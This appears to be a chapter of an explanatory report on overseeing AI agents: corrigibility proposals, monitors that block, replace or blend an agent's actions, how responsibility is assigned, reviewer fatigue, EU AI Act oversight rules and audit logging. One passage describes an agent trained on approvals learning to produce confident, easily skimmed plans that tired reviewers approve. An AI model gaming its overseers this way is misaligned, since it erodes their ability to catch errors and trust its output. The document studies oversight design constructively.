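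*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a reply to the Off-Switch Game, argues that a shutdown command should work even if the agent's model of what people want has errors. It proposes a small, verified module that can override the agent even when much of the agent's other software is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks deference to people above the task in the agent's aims, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The agent's deference then no longer relies on its being uncertain about what people want, but developers still have to train the agent to have those aims.

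Developers can measure how often an agent fails to ask by checking a random sample of the actions it didn't ask about. If a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful actions, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. That might be good enough for editing files but not for deleting data from a production database, so a monitor should check those deletions whether or not the agent asks.

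## Who is accountable for an action that a monitor changed?

When an overridden action does harm, people who ask who is responsible may mean different things. Causal responsibility concerns who or what made a difference to the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns who owes others an explanation and deserves blame if it isn't good enough. Legal liability concerns who has to pay compensation or face a penalty. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, also discuss role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, and point out that a person can have a duty to prevent something but little power to do so.

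Software can cause harm but can't pay compensation, so moral and legal responsibility falls on the people and organisations that built, chose or configured the agent and the monitor, or approved the action.

### Four ways for a decision to go wrong

If the coding agent proposes to delete `orders*` and the monitor allows it, both contribute to the loss of the customers' orders. Who deserves blame depends on what the people involved could have known and done. A user who gave the agent write access to production for a test-data task owes much of the explanation. If the user restricted the agent to a test server and the restriction failed, the software's supplier owes most of it. Whether the company could recover its losses from the supplier would depend largely on their contract.

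A monitor can also do harm by blocking a useful action. If an agent tries to stop a script that is charging customers twice and the monitor vetoes the command, the veto becomes one reason the charges continue. This harm is easy to overlook because the log shows only that the monitor blocked a command. Whoever wrote the rule should explain why there was no quick way to get an exception. The overcharged customers would normally claim their money from the company, whichever program was at fault.

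When a monitor replaces an agent's action, the monitor may be the only cause of a loss. In the ReplayRCA experiment, one monitor changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and the extra €9.60 came entirely from that change. But if the agent had proposed €50, the same replacement would have reduced the loss, even though the amount was still wrong. To judge a replacement, we have to compare it with both the agent's own action and a veto. A company that lets its monitor replace actions should also test the replacements, which it wouldn't need to do for a monitor that can only block.

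Blending can produce an action that neither controller chose. In the earlier refund example, the agent proposed €80, the monitor proposed €10, and the average was €45. If the item did arrive broken, the customer gets €35 too little, even though the agent proposed the right amount. The monitor's estimate was wrong, but the monitor didn't choose €45. The person who decided to average the two amounts is the most accountable. This is even clearer for the car that averaged a safe left turn and a safe right turn and hit the obstacle, because neither controller had made a mistake.

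Several parties can be responsible for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that a user and a supplier can each owe a full explanation for it, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide up. They separate this duty to explain, which they call answerability, from blame. A user who took every reasonable precaution still owes an explanation to the people harmed, because the user's role included guarding against that kind of harm. The user might offer a justification by showing that the agent acted correctly, or an excuse by showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem. Blame is appropriate only if both the justification and the excuse fail. Their theory doesn't cover who should pay for the harm.

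### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automatic system. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share is

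share = (entropy of the outcome once we know what the automation did) / (entropy of the outcome)

The person's share of responsibility is zero if we can predict the outcome perfectly from the automation's behaviour, and 100% if that behaviour doesn't help us predict the outcome at all.

Suppose a program labels half of an agent's commands safe and half dangerous, and a person makes the final decision. If the person is equally likely to disagree with either label, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.

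| How often the person disagrees with the label | Entropy left | Person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignores the label) | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |

The measure captures influence but not good judgement, so a person who reversed every tenth label at random would also have a share of 47%. It doesn't account for the stakes either, so someone who disagrees with only 1% of labels has a small share even if those disagreements save the company's database.

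The person's causal share tends to shrink as the automation improves. Suppose the program labels 99% of commands correctly, the person alone would judge 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two would disagree about 20.6% of commands, and the program would be right in 96% of those disagreements. Unless the person can tell which disagreements the program gets wrong, their best policy is to follow the program every time, which leaves them with a causal share of zero even though they have the final say.

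Douer and Meyer conclude that a general policy of keeping "humans in the loop" can be misleading. They applied their model to autonomous weapons, where governments often promise human involvement, and found that the human share of responsibility was often low even when people performed major functions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they tested the model on people aided by classification systems of varying quality. The model was useful for predicting both what people did and how responsible they felt, once the researchers allowed for some systematic biases.

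The 2018 measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't tell us who caused a particular accident. It also assumes that the person and the automation behave in a stable way and that their characteristics are known. An alternative that Douer and Meyer discuss applies to single events and gives each party a score of

1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other parties' choices, that would make this party's choice decisive. Suppose two reviewers approve the deletion of `orders*`. If one veto would have stopped it, each reviewer's choice was decisive, so N is 0 and both score 1. If the company requires two vetoes, neither reviewer could have prevented the deletion alone, so N is 1 and both score ½.

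This score does not account for chance or how reliable each party normally is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) presents measures for past events that account for both, as well as the person's role and authority.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system that they could barely control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator's blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

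One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. Part of the core melted. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

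The operators did much to cause the outcome by overriding a safety system that was working correctly, but they were much less morally responsible for it because the information they had in the control room was misleading. Boeing's safety analysis for MCAS similarly relied on pilots to diagnose a fault within seconds.

A user who approves an agent's commands can be in the same position. A prompt to approve a deletion may show `orders*` without listing the tables it matches, and it may be the fiftieth prompt of the day. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a company relies on such approvals, the log will still record that a person authorised the deletion.

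The usual reply is that naming a responsible person is useful even if that person rarely changes the outcome. Someone who will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand clear information, a working stop button and enough time to use it, and may refuse to approve a system without them. Baum and colleagues partly support this reply, arguing that suppliers have their own duty to provide systems that people can oversee, and that nobody should deploy a system that people cannot oversee.

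The incentive depends on who bears the loss. Suppose better review software would cost a company €20,000 a year and reduce the expected annual damage to its customers from €100,000 to €50,000. If the company has to compensate them, the software saves it €30,000 a year. If it can blame an employee and avoid paying, the software only adds €20,000 a year to its costs. The company therefore has to remain liable even when it names an overseer, and the overseer needs the power to refuse a bad system.

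### Overseers worn down by their work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and repeatedly asks for approval, so users start to rely on shortcuts. For example, experienced developers may assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. People who let agents do most of the work also get less practice at the skills they need to notice a mistake or take over.

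Training could make this worse. If developers treat every approval as a sign of success, the agent learns to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agent's approval rate would rise even if its actions became no safer.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest changes to both the software and the job:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
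- The agent groups related changes so that a person can review them together.
- Companies plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The reviewer is not someone who benefits if the action goes ahead.

Grouped review suits file edits that the user can still reject, but it comes too late for a deletion that the agent has already carried out. A company can directly test how well its reviewers are doing by planting errors. If the tests show that reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands and the company changes nothing, it can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing the next one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

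Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, not a new experiment. Much of that research concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation, and some of it is developers' accounts of their own experience. The case that people approve too readily is strong. There is less evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill, and critics may be right that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

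### Deciding the rules before the run

If people can't review every action well, they have to make some of the important decisions before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues propose that the user write down the purpose of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the user checks what the agent did and revises the instructions for next time.

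One example is an agent that manages a research leader's email. It reasonably declines a student's meeting request because other appointments seem more urgent. After several weeks of similar decisions, the student has no supervision. A monitor that checked each reply separately might find nothing wrong. The research leader could have prevented this by telling the agent that students' requests have priority, or noticed it by reviewing a week of replies together.

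For the database clean-up, the user could give the agent a list of tables that it may delete and require it to ask about any others. The monitor could then check each command against the list. Such a plan also makes it easier to work out who should answer for a mistake:

| What went wrong | Who has to explain it first |
|---|---|
| The user put `orders` on the list by mistake | The user |
| The list was right, but the software didn't enforce it | The supplier |
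| Earlier logs showed the problem, but the user didn't read them | The user |
| The logs were impossible to understand | The supplier |

Planners can't anticipate everything, and Baum and colleagues intend planning to complement intervention during the run. They also warn that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on the findings.

### What the law requires

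*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it in a safe state. An agent may need more than a stop button to meet that last requirement, as the half-finished database migration showed.

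These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

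Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk but does not list ordinary coding agents among them. The agent in the database example would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though it could destroy a company's records.

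Article 14 gives people the power to override a system, but it doesn't determine who pays when they use that power badly or not at all. Under section 2 of Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. Section 5 lets the insurer recover the money from anyone else who is responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the main controller, its safety monitor or a sensor failed.

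The Act as passed in 2018 treats a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A car that steers while its driver has to watch the road doesn't qualify, and the driver may be personally liable under ordinary negligence law. A user who has to approve a coding agent's commands is more like that driver than a passenger. Under the Act, the insurer also isn't liable to the person in charge of a vehicle if the accident was wholly due to that person negligently letting it drive itself when this wasn't appropriate.

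### What a record must contain

None of these questions can be answered reliably from a log that contains only executed actions. Such a log would show a refund of €12.26 and make it look like the agent's mistake. The agent's own transcript may be no better. As described earlier, some monitors rewrite a command and return the new version to the agent as if it were the original. A useful record therefore has to come from the layer that makes the final decision, and it needs at least the first four entries in this table:

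| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete all tables matching `orders*` |
| Executed action | Delete `orders_test` |
| Reason for the change | The pattern also matched `orders`, which holds customers' orders |
| Who or what decided | Monitoring program, version 12, under a rule written by the database team |
| Information available | The user's request and a list of matching tables |

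The last entry matters for moral responsibility. A reviewer who saw that `orders` was on the list and approved the broad deletion anyway deserves more blame than one who saw only the pattern. For a blended action, the record should contain both proposals and the weight given to each. The record should also include actions the monitor allowed, since investigators will need to examine any harmful action that passed unchanged.

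The monitor should record its reason when it makes the decision, because an explanation written after an accident may be a guess. Even then, the recorded reason may not describe what caused a language model's decision. Investigators can check it by rerunning the same monitor on the same information, with and without the detail the reason cites.

EU law requires less than this. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, including those that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article doesn't specifically require separate entries for proposed and executed actions. It requires the names of the people who verified a result only for certain biometric identification systems. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with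 the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart isn't enough to prove that human oversight exists. A company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where difficult cases go.

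Six months may also be too short a time to keep records. If a monitor wrongly narrows a clean-up in January and leaves personal data in place, an auditor might not find the data until the following year. The records may also be spread across several companies. One may supply the language model, another the agent and a third the monitor, while the customer sets the permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. A shared identifier for each proposed action would let investigators match the companies' logs, if contracts require the companies to keep the logs and hand them over.
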